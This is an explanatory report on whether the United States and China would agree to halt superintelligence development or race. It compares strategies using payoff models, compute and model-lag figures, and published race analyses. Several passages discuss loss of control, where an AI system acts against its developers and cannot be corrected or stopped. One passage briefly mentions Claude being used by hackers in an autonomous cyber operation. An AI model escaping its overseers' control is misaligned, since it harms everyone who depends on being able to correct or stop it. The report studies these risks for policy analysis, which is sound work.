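# Whether the United States and China Would Halt Superintelligence Development Instead of Racing

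## The three strategies and who would choose between them

Superintelligence is AI that vastly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, and some researchers doubt that anyone will soon. A government that takes the prospect seriously can try to build it first, or at least no later than its rivals. It can also threaten to wreck a rival's attempt, or agree with its rivals that they will all stop. The American and Chinese governments have most of the say in which of these happens, because companies in their countries build nearly all of the most capable models.

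In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Trump still rejected any "brakes" on American development and claimed that the United States led China by a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). By early December, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was warning that superintelligence would come soon. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI without limits, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).

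### Terms, and a warning about one of them

In official American usage, "super intelligence" now means AI in general. Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "AI". For now, the new name keeps the existing statutory definition of AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"* (2026). That definition would cover a tax office's fraud-detection program. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until late November, to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" announced in a White House fact sheet, which The Korea Times quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), therefore refers to talks about AI, not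 talks about whether to build something smarter than everyone alive. Below, "superintelligence" always has the technical meaning.

Frontier AI means the most capable models that exist at a given time. Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI. Researchers measure the amount of computation used in training in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but labels the figure speculative. Researchers usually count stocks of chips in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022.

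Automated AI research is the use of AI to improve AI. If it works well, each generation of systems shortens the wait for the next, and progress could accelerate. Even a lead of a few months therefore worries governments, because the leading state might turn it into a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to overpower or dictate to all others. Acceleration also leaves developers less time to notice that something has gone wrong. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they can no longer correct or stop it. A state would gain nothing from winning the race if it then lost control of what it built, and much of the disagreement about strategy is over how likely that is.

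### Race, deterrence and halt

In a race, each state develops superintelligence as fast as it can. It may do so because it wants the prize for arriving first or because it fears arriving second. If it could be confident that its rival had stopped, a state that only feared being second would have reason to stop too, but one that wanted the prize would not.

Deterrence means keeping a rival from pursuing superintelligence by threatening to disable its project or to retaliate. The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which the threat is sabotage. Deterrence requires no formal agreement, and a state can practise it while advancing its own project, so in practice it may be hard to tell from racing.

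A halt is an agreed stop to work that raises frontier capability towards superintelligence, while other uses of AI continue. For example, a hospital could keep its diagnostic software, and a company could keep selling a chatbot it had already trained. People often use "halt" interchangeably with "pause", "permanent ban" and "slowdown". A pause is a halt with a planned end, while a permanent ban has no provision for resuming. Under a slowdown, the parties keep developing frontier AI at an agreed, slower pace, so they reach the same capabilities later and perhaps better prepared. One might object that a permanent ban gives up the benefits of superintelligence for good, or that a two-year pause is too short to solve the safety problems, but neither objection has much force against the other policy.

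Restraint can also be unilateral or mutual. A government can stop its own companies immediately without its rival's agreement, but it then bears all the losses from stopping and has no promise that its rival will stop too. Under mutual restraint, each side stops on the condition that the other does. Most serious proposals are for mutual restraint, where the hard part is the agreement.

### One published comparison

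In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare the dangers of four scenarios. Both work on the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit concerned above all with extinction risk from AI. Two of the scenarios are forms of racing. In "US National Project", the American government takes over AI development, aims for superintelligence and tries to use it to control AI development everywhere. In "Light-Touch", which resembles the present, private companies race one another and the government mostly lets them. "Threat of Sabotage" is a form of deterrence. In "Off Switch and Halt", the world first builds the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work, and later uses them.

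| Scenario in Barnett and Scher | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Misuse covers attacks by terrorists and other malicious or careless people. Lock-in means the world gets stuck with a harmful order, such as a stable global dictatorship.

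Barnett and Scher favour the halt and call the other three reckless. The halt would cover both the development and deployment of frontier systems, and it might last for decades, until researchers have solved the technical problems that make such systems unsafe. They concede that the political will for this does not exist. For now, they ask governments to build an off switch, meaning the ability to stop, whether or not those governments yet agree that they should.

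The ratings are the two researchers' own judgments and follow mainly from how they describe each scenario. They also start from the view that building superintelligence soon would, by default, lead to loss of control, and a reader who thinks that unlikely would fill in the first column differently. In the top row, the "low" ratings for loss of control and war are for a halt that is in force and holding. The table has no row for a halt that one party secretly breaks, which a suspicious defence ministry would ask about first. Barnett and Scher do list "difficult to implement" among the drawbacks, but that difficulty is also a risk and belongs in the comparison.

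### Why the choice is mainly American and Chinese

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Trump's figure of a "year or more" is within that range but well above the average.

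A more recent figure, often used as a proxy for China's lag, measures how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January. For each day, it took the leading open model and found the latest date on which the frontier had not been significantly better. When it required the open model to score higher than the older frontier, the lag grew to six months.

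The comparison is between open and closed models, not between China and the United States. Chinese companies do make many of the strongest open models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the index when OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4. But American companies also publish open models, and some Chinese models are closed. Epoch warns that its estimate probably understates the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading closed laboratories do not always release their best work. The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning with furniture assembly.

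By contrast, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index describes the performance gap between the two countries as "effectively closed" (quoted in Business Today, 2026), with Anthropic's top model leading by just 2.7% in March. The two accounts conflict on whether Chinese models have ever taken the lead, but they are closer on the size of the lead than they look, because a few per cent on a leaderboard can equal several months of work. Months seem the better unit here, since a government planning a halt or a race needs to know how long it would have. If the United States stopped alone, Chinese developers would close the average lead in roughly seven months if they kept their pace. They might well slow down, because some of their progress probably comes from learning from American systems.

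The American lead in compute is far larger. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

New production looks unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so Huawei's output would equal about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4% of Nvidia's total. The tightest constraint at present is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output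 could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. American export controls also keep advanced chipmaking machines out of China, and Epoch does not expect SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, to get past the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before the end of the decade.

These figures are for nominal compute, and some Chinese compute is hard to track. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch notes that this count excludes the chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, which American rules generally permit. Chinese models trail American ones by months despite the wide gap in hardware, which suggests that Chinese developers use their chips efficiently, learn quickly from American work, or both. Counting chips inside China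 would therefore give a poor picture of what Chinese companies can train.

Other countries matter mostly as suppliers. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026). Even Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korean makers, according to Epoch. Taiwan and South Korea could therefore help to enforce a halt or hinder it. Neither has the models and data centres to race against the United States and China.

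Epoch estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. So the American side of the race consists mostly of companies spending their own and their investors' money with the government's approval. A president who wanted to stop them would have to deal with only a few firms, though these are rich and well connected.

### Interest, belief and feasibility

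Whether the two governments would halt depends on whether a halt is in each state's interest, whether its leaders believe that it is, and whether the parties could keep to a halt once they had agreed to it. The answers can differ. A halt might serve both countries while both leaders remain convinced that the race is winnable, or both might want a halt and still refuse because neither could check on the other. Evidence on one question is often poor evidence on the others. Trump's remark about brakes, for example, is evidence of what he believes, or wants others to think he believes, but not of whether inspectors could find a hidden data centre.

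All of this assumes that superintelligence can be built, and not everyone accepts that. Barnett and Scher think that AI smarter than the smartest humans might arrive in the 2020s or 2030s. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that intelligence is not a single scale on which machines could rise far above people. They think what matters is power, the ability to change the world, and they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as earlier general technologies did. Benchmarks cannot settle the dispute. Epoch's index rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 159 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, which is fast progress, but no score on the index marks superintelligence, and nobody knows whether further progress will lead to it.

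People often cite doubt that superintelligence is near as an argument against a halt, but it weakens the case for racing just as much. If superintelligence is decades away, stopping now gives up useful technology to avoid a danger that is not yet close. But a crash programme would bring no decisive strategic advantage either, only ordinary commercial and military gains, some of which the other side would match within months. A government that held this view would compete in AI as it competes in other industries, and would have little reason to cut corners on safety to get there first.

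## When racing pays and when halting pays

Suppose somebody could build superintelligence within the next decade or so. Each government then has to weigh what it would gain by building it first against what it would lose if the attempt went wrong, and guess what its rival will do. Under some assumptions, but not others, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, as opponents of a halt often say. These assumptions are definite enough to write as formulas.

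### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*. He starts with the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. A lead of one to three years on superintelligence could then give as large an advantage as the coalition had over Iraq, and if AI research accelerated sharply, a few months might be enough.

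He does not think nuclear weapons would protect the loser. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained.

Aschenbrenner also argues that a dictator with superintelligence could police a country with millions of obedient robots and would no longer need to fear a coup or an uprising, so the dictatorship might never end. He admits he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, but he thinks its record, including the mass detention of Uyghurs, makes the risk intolerable. He calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also understand its value, and in a tight race each side would expect the other to break the treaty and rush ahead.

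His argument about safety matters most to anyone who fears loss of control. A country with a two-year lead could stop for six months at a critical moment to make its systems safer and still reach superintelligence first, but a country with a two-month lead could not. On this view, the way to develop superintelligence safely is to win by a wide margin, because a government that gives up its lead also gives up the time it would need to be careful.

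Aschenbrenner thought China might outbuild the United States in data centres and make enough good chips on its existing production lines, but Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's. A more serious problem for his safety argument is that a six-month stop would use up nearly all of the average American lead. By his own standard, a lead that small is much closer to the tight race he feared than to the comfortable lead he wanted.

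Anthropic restated the case in a 2026 essay describing two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028. It argued that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI, that they have a substantial lead in compute, and that their main task is to avoid helping China catch up. This claim is narrower than Aschenbrenner's, because a country can protect its lead by restricting chip exports without rushing its own research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written in January that democracies must move fast to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Doing both is hard with a lead of a few months.

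A planner in Beijing who distrusted Washington could make the same argument for racing. If both governments accepted it, China would race harder and the American lead would probably shrink, along with the time for safety work that the lead was supposed to provide.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the premises used to justify racing but argues that they support not racing. It assumes that superintelligence would be decisive and does not estimate how hard it would be to control.

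In this account, the case for racing rests on two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. This requires the jump in capability to be sudden, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual one, and to defeat nuclear deterrence. The second is that states act rationally, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence would mean. A state that did not understand this would have no reason to race.

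If an American project is about to make China's nuclear deterrent useless, it threatens China's survival and gives China reason to attack it. China might use cyber operations, conventional strikes on data centres and chip plants, or even small nuclear weapons, hoping that the war would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger. China might not understand what superintelligence would do, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no race to win. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely for something that needs so much electricity and construction. Or China might expect to win, but that requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety.

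The same premises also make loss of control more harmful and more likely. A system that could overpower the Chinese armed forces could overpower the American ones too, so the harm from losing control would be as large as the advantage from keeping it. To be decisive, the system would have to get ahead of every other frontier system, which suggests very fast progress, perhaps from automated AI research. Safety methods that worked on one generation might then fail on the next before anyone could replace them.

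Even a controlled superintelligence would give enormous power to the few people who ran it. Katzke and Futerman doubt that Congress or the courts could restrain an agency, a company or a president with a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country. An American victory might therefore end the liberal democracy that the race was meant to protect.

The argument about war has a timing problem. A rival can attack a project in time only if it can tell that the project is about to succeed, but Katzke and Futerman's decisive advantage depends on a sudden jump, which would give little warning. China could see the data centres, as they say, but it already sees enormous American data centres and does not attack them, and a satellite photograph does not show which training run will produce the jump. The danger of war is probably greatest when progress is fast enough to threaten permanent defeat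 but slow enough for the rival to see it coming. Nobody knows whether there would be such a period or how long it would last.

It is also unclear whether winning the race would give the United States a decisive advantage. Mateusz, in an essay written at Convergence Analysis, the research organisation where Katzke works, separates two claims that proponents of racing tend to conflate. The first is that AI might, in principle, give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage. The second is the stronger claim that the United States could get that advantage soon enough to justify the investment, while its rivals did what they could to prevent it. He points out that the United States failed to impose its will on Vietnam and Afghanistan, which were far weaker than China is. This objection has some force, but those wars were attempts to decide how another country was governed. Disarming a rival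 is less demanding and would be enough for Aschenbrenner's purposes.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that a rival could steal the winner's models, or enough of its research to erase much of the lead. They accept that a rapid acceleration in AI research could open a large gap, but doubt that even this would guarantee a decisive advantage. They also note that such an acceleration would raise the risk of losing control. They conclude only that governments should modestly lower their estimate of what racing is worth. History gives some support for caution about first-mover advantages. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, recall that the United States had the atomic bomb to itself for four years, and that the arms race that followed brought the country closer to destruction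 than ever before.

If superintelligence would not give the winner a decisive advantage, the case for racing is much weaker. Part of the case against racing is weaker too, because China would have less reason to start a war over an American project. Mateusz expects the two countries could then end up in something like the Cold War, with better weapons on both sides and no way for either to win.

The argument about concentrated power is limited in a different way, because it may not persuade the leaders who decide whether to race. It gives Americans a reason to fear an American victory, but China's leaders already hold concentrated power and may not see more of it as a drawback. An American president might not either, even if it were bad for the country, since the president could be one of the people who gained the power.

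### From a trust dilemma to numbers

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Each side would rather stop if the other stops, and races only out of fear that the other will. A government in this position will keep to a halt if it has enough assurance that its rival is doing the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so a government will cheat on a halt whenever it can get away with it, and both sides end up worse off than if they had stopped.

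They give an example of a government without that assurance. The United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 90% chance of controlling it and a 10% chance of disaster. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, leading to either loss of control or Chinese domination, which it considers equally bad. It therefore builds, since 10% is less than 20%. But by the same reasoning, an agreement that cut the chance of China building it below 10% would make holding back safer.

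Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs are 10 for each state if both hold back, 2 for a state that races alone, 1 for each if both race, and 0 for a state that holds back while the other races. With those numbers, a state should hold back as long as it thinks its rival is at least 11% likely to do the same, which is why they can say that verification need not be close to perfect. But proponents of racing would reject the payoff of 2 because they think winning alone is worth more than a mutual halt, so payoffs based on the opposite assumption cannot settle the matter. It would be more useful to know under what conditions winning alone would be worth less than a mutual halt.

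In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leader and a follower that each choose whether to pause or advance their AI programme. Each state has four possible payoffs.

| Payoff | What the states do | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| C | Both pause | (1 − p₀)(Y + χZ) − d |
| T | This state advances and its rival does not respond | (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − c |
| R | Both advance | (1 − p₂)(Y + χZ) − c |
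| S | This state waits while its rival advances | (1 − p₁)Y − d |

Y is the value the state places on survival, regardless of who is in control. Z is the extra value it places on having strategic control. χ (chi) is the state's share of that control in a contested race, between 0 and 1, and the two states' shares add up to 1. The cost of active development is c, and the cost of pausing to the end is d. The probability of catastrophe is p₀ if neither state advances, p₁ if one does and p₂ if both do.

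Each formula multiplies what the state would have if it survived by the chance of surviving, then subtracts the cost. If only one state advances, it gets all of Z and the other gets none. If both advance or both wait, each gets its share. Gan assumes that these shares are the same in a mutual pause as in a race, so neither state surrenders its share by pausing. Catastrophe destroys both Y and Z for everyone.

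Gan's illustrative values are Y = 1, Z = 4, equal shares (χ = 0.5), p₀ = 0.1, c = 0.8 and d = 0.2. He says no evidence guides the choice of Y and Z. With these values, a mutual pause is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each state. Gan sets p₁ at 0.2 and p₂ at 0.4, and he assumes throughout that the game is a prisoner's dilemma. But changing only the risks p₁ and p₂ in his formulas produces three other games. The last three rows below are calculated from his formulas but are not his results, and none of the rows is an estimate of the real danger.

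| p₁ | p₂ | C | T | R | S | Order of payoffs | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | T > C > R > S | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | T > C > S > R | Chicken |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | C > T > R > S | Stag hunt (trust dilemma) |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | C > T > S > R | Pausing is always best |

In each row, comparing T with C shows what a state should do if its rival pauses, and comparing R with S shows what it should do if its rival advances.

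In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by advancing, whether the other advances or halts. Both therefore race and receive a payoff of 1.0, although a mutual pause would have given each 2.5. Opponents of a halt usually have this situation in mind. A halt is still possible, but the parties need a way to detect cheating and respond to it, which is the subject of most of Gan's paper.

In chicken, an all-out race is so dangerous that a state does better to yield than to join one (0.6 against 0.4). But the best result is still to advance while the rival yields, so each state wants to convince the other that it will never stop. It therefore makes sense for a state to refuse publicly to slow down, or to make large investments that would be painful to abandon. If both states do this, they get the race that neither wanted. A halt is also hard to protect, because a threat to resume racing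 if the other side cheats is not believable when carrying it out would leave the threatening state worse off.

Katzke and Futerman call the stag hunt a trust dilemma. A state prefers a mutual pause to winning alone, but would still rather race than pause if its rival races. With the numbers in the table, it should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to pause, compared with 11% in Katzke and Futerman's example. Verification can be imperfect in both cases, but how much error a state can tolerate depends on how much worse it is to pause while its rival races than to race too.

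In the bottom row, each state would pause whatever its rival did, because the added danger of joining a race would outweigh the benefit. A government that believed these numbers would not need a treaty to stop its own companies, but it would still want one, because its payoff falls from 2.5 to 0.4 if the rival continues development.

Advancing alone is worth T = 5(1 − p₁) − 0.8 and a mutual pause is worth C = 2.5, so advancing alone is worth less once p₁ passes 0.34. Waiting beats joining the race once p₂ passes about 0.53 if p₁ is 0.2, or 0.60 if p₁ is 0.4.

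These two thresholds help locate the disagreement between Aschenbrenner and his critics. People who warn about an AI race are usually talking about p₂, the risk when everyone is rushing. A government can accept that p₂ is very high and still want to cheat on a halt, because the temptation to cheat depends on p₁, the risk when one state goes ahead with no one close behind. Aschenbrenner claims that a comfortable lead would make p₁ low. Katzke and Futerman reply that the sudden jump needed for a decisive advantage would make p₁ high even for a leader without close rivals. The threshold of 0.34 is also high enough that, with these values, a government that put the risk from its own lone project at one in four should still prefer that project to a halt.

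### What else moves the thresholds

How much a government values control makes a large difference. If Z is 2 instead of 4, halting becomes better than advancing alone once p₁ passes 0.20. If Z is 10, that threshold rises to about 0.45. With equal shares, no value of Z can push it above 0.55, because catastrophe would destroy control along with everything else, and a halt leaves each state with half of the control it wants. A government that cared much more about survival, with Y at 10 and Z still at 4, would prefer the halt once p₁ passed 0.19.

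Katzke and Futerman's assumption that states put survival first matters a lot here. A state that only wants to avoid being dominated has a small Z. But they quote both Aschenbrenner and Amodei talking about using AI to secure lasting supremacy, which suggests that some Americans have a larger Z.

Expectations about who would win also matter. If the leader gets an 80% share of control and the follower 20%, with everything else as before, the leader prefers a mutual pause once p₁ exceeds 0.12, but the follower does so only once it exceeds 0.56. A pause freezes their positions, so the leader keeps most of what it wants while the follower gives up its best chance to overtake. On these assumptions, China, as the follower, would be more tempted than the United States to break a halt.

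That result depends on the leader believing that a halt would preserve its advantage. If it instead expected 90% of the control from racing but only half from a mutual halt, perhaps because a treaty would treat the two countries as equals, it would prefer an open race as long as it thought the chance of catastrophe in that race was below about 28%. Both governments could hold such expectations, although they can't both be right, and then neither would want a halt on equal terms.

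Gan assumes that pausing costs less than developing. A government that counted the medical advances and economic growth it would miss might disagree. If the cost of pausing, d, rises from 0.2 to 1.0, the threshold for p₁ rises from 0.34 to 0.50, and the stag hunt in the table turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. The design of a halt therefore affects whether states want it. A halt that let hospitals and companies keep using existing AI would have a lower d than one that shut down all AI.

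Governments may also disagree about the risks, and this could be the largest obstacle. Suppose Washington believes the numbers for the stag hunt and Beijing believes those for the prisoner's dilemma. Washington would stop if Beijing did, but Beijing would advance in either case, so both race. If Washington instead believed the numbers in the bottom row, it would stop alone, and Beijing would go ahead without competition. The same logic applies if the roles are reversed. A halt that relies on each side's own fear of AI needs both sides to be afraid, and evidence that convinces only one of them could leave that side worse off.

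*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even governments that tried to act responsibly would probably disagree about what was safe. The government with the lowest estimate of the risk is the most likely to go ahead, and its estimate is more likely than a middling one to be too low.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, fixes the chance that a racing winner causes a catastrophe at 15%, based on surveys of experts, and varies how bad the catastrophe would be. It sets the benefit of a safe win at 1 and allows the harm from a catastrophe to be many times larger. Gan's formulas cannot directly represent harm greater than that benefit, because in them a catastrophe only wipes out what the state would have had. The other variables are the gap in capability between the two states, the winner's advantage (from none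 to winner-takes-all), and uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.

They find four "strategic worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, it is stable for both to race or for both to pause, and the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the leader is cautious because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

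Thresholds for racing and pausing can be calculated from their formulas. In a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about the technology, two equal states are bound to race if losing control would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does, and between these values they face a problem of trust. With twice as much technological uncertainty, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then does less to improve a state's chances. With the original uncertainty but a winner's advantage of 0.7 instead of 1, they are about 0.8 and 5.9.

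At a risk of 15%, then, a government can rationally keep to a mutual halt if it thinks losing control would be about as bad as winning would be good. In a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, it has to think losing control would be clearly worse. That view is easy to hold if losing control means human extinction, but harder if a leader imagines an expensive accident. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven based on the paper, stresses that the developer would suffer along with its rival. The Manhattan Project's scientists were building a weapon that endangered its target, whereas a superintelligence could be as intelligent as intended and still turn against the people who built it.

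The model values pausing somewhat too highly. Roussel and colleagues assume that when both states pause, one of them still wins, with no risk of catastrophe. That describes careful development better than a halt, in which nobody would reach superintelligence until the halt ended. A government that would have to wait for decades, or that expected the halt to collapse halfway through, should value pausing less than the model assumes. Roussel and colleagues also assume that both states know how bad losing control would be, and leave differing beliefs for later work.

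### What each side knows about the other

These calculations take the risk of catastrophe as given. In practice, governments and companies choose how much risk to run, and their choice depends on what they know about their competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this choice. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins, and its chance of avoiding disaster equals its level of safety. A team can therefore improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions. The model also includes enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

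Disaster is less likely when there is less enmity between the teams and when skill matters more than recklessness in developing the technology. More surprisingly, information can make disaster more likely. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities ranging from 0 to 2, so that skill matters a good deal, the model's formulas give a zero chance of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own. The chance rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and to about 42% if both teams know both capabilities. A team that sees a competitor close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead, but it has no particular reason to do so if it doesn't know how close the competitor is.

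Secrecy does not always reduce the risk. With an enmity of 0.5 and capability between 0 and 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% with full information and 78% with private information. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

Some race models assume that the highest score always wins, which leaves no room for luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) relaxes this assumption by adding a measure of decisiveness, which is how much a small lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. When decisiveness is low, a weaker state may still win through a lucky discovery. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then raises a state's chance of winning by more.

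In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states that learn each other's capability compete less if they are far apart but cut safety drastically if they are close. The model also finds public information less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the first nuclear bomb as an example. The American government pressed on without knowing how far Germany had got, and Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

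Suppose inspections under a halt showed the United States and China how capable each other's systems were. If a lead of a few months would decide everything, as Aschenbrenner thinks it might, learning that they were nearly level could make the race more reckless if the halt later broke down. If months matter less than that, the same inspections would probably make even a failed agreement safer than none. But both models describe states that are already racing, and neither includes the main benefit of inspections, that they might prevent the race.

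The number of competitors also matters. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams make disaster more likely both when teams have no information and when they have full information. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these could compete at the frontier today because of the cost. But if training became much cheaper, two governments that had escaped their own dilemma could face another with a third party.

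Models don't show whether real people behave this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race. The experimenters varied the maximum private risk across three treatments to test whether unsafe choices depended on the level of risk, personal attitudes to risk or a player's position in the race. As the title indicates, falling behind drove the unsafe choices. However, the participants were individuals rather than governments, and the risks they took were private, whereas a catastrophe from superintelligence would affect everyone.

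If governments behave similarly, a long American lead would make American developers more cautious but push Chinese ones to take more risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states deploy risky technologies, is less pessimistic. In its model, a laggard that is not very capable or not very hostile uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. But China is a capable laggard, and the hostility between the two countries depends partly on how they treat each other during the race. Export controls that keep China behind might therefore reduce the danger by limiting what it can build, or increase it by making Chinese developers more desperate.

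## The risks and events that could make a government prefer a halt

Leaders have to judge the danger of superintelligence for themselves, and events can change their minds, whereas in race models the danger is a given number. The four main risks are loss of control, a rival's decisive advantage or the war it might provoke, misuse by third parties, and upheaval at home. Some of these are reasons to halt, while others are reasons to race harder or only to set stricter rules for domestic companies.

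### What each risk argues for

Loss of control is the strongest reason for a halt, because it would ruin the winner along with everyone else. In Gan's example, a state stops wanting to cheat on a mutual pause once it thinks that continuing its project while the other side pauses has more than about a one-in-three chance of ending in catastrophe. But leaders who take the danger seriously may still prefer other responses. If they think accidents come from carelessness, they can make their own companies test and monitor their systems better. If they blame haste, they may want a longer lead to allow more time for safety, as Aschenbrenner did.

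A mutual halt makes sense to leaders who believe that even a careful developer with plenty of time couldn't control a superintelligence, and that one built badly abroad would harm their own country. If they think care and time might be enough, they will trust their own project. Leaders who doubt that a badly built foreign superintelligence would harm their country might stop their own project, but would have little reason to bargain over anyone else's.

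Fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage can lead a government to prefer a halt if it expects to lose the race. If Beijing thought it could not catch up, a halt that preserved its independence would be better than a race that ended it. If it still hoped to overtake the United States, the same fear would be a reason to speed up. This fear usually supports racing. Trump cited it in September 2026 when he rejected calls for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*.

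The danger of a preventive war mainly affects the leading state, since a desperate rival would attack whoever was ahead. This danger can make a halt attractive even to leaders who are confident they can control what they build. In Gan's prisoner's dilemma, a lone project has a 20% risk of catastrophe. If the rival might also start an equally ruinous war, adding that war to his formula makes a mutual pause worth more than going ahead alone once the chance of war reaches about 18%. However, the leading state could instead hide its data centres or defend them better, which would look to the rival like preparation for a final sprint.

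Misuse is different because neither government gains from it. A terrorist with a model that helps design a pathogen threatens both countries. Domestic rules can prevent much misuse, since a government can tell companies whom to serve and what to refuse. But those rules fail once anyone can download an equally capable model, and the best open models have recently trailed the closed ones by only about four months. A government that thought a capability too dangerous for anyone to have would need other countries to stop building models with that capability, or at least to stop publishing them. An agreement against publishing dangerous models would be much narrower than a halt.

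Misuse can also be a reason to build more capable AI. After hackers used Anthropic's Claude model in 2025 to carry out most of a cyber operation autonomously, the company argued that the same abilities made Claude crucial for defence. A government that accepts this argument will want its defenders to have the best model available and be reluctant to stop improving it while attackers improve theirs.

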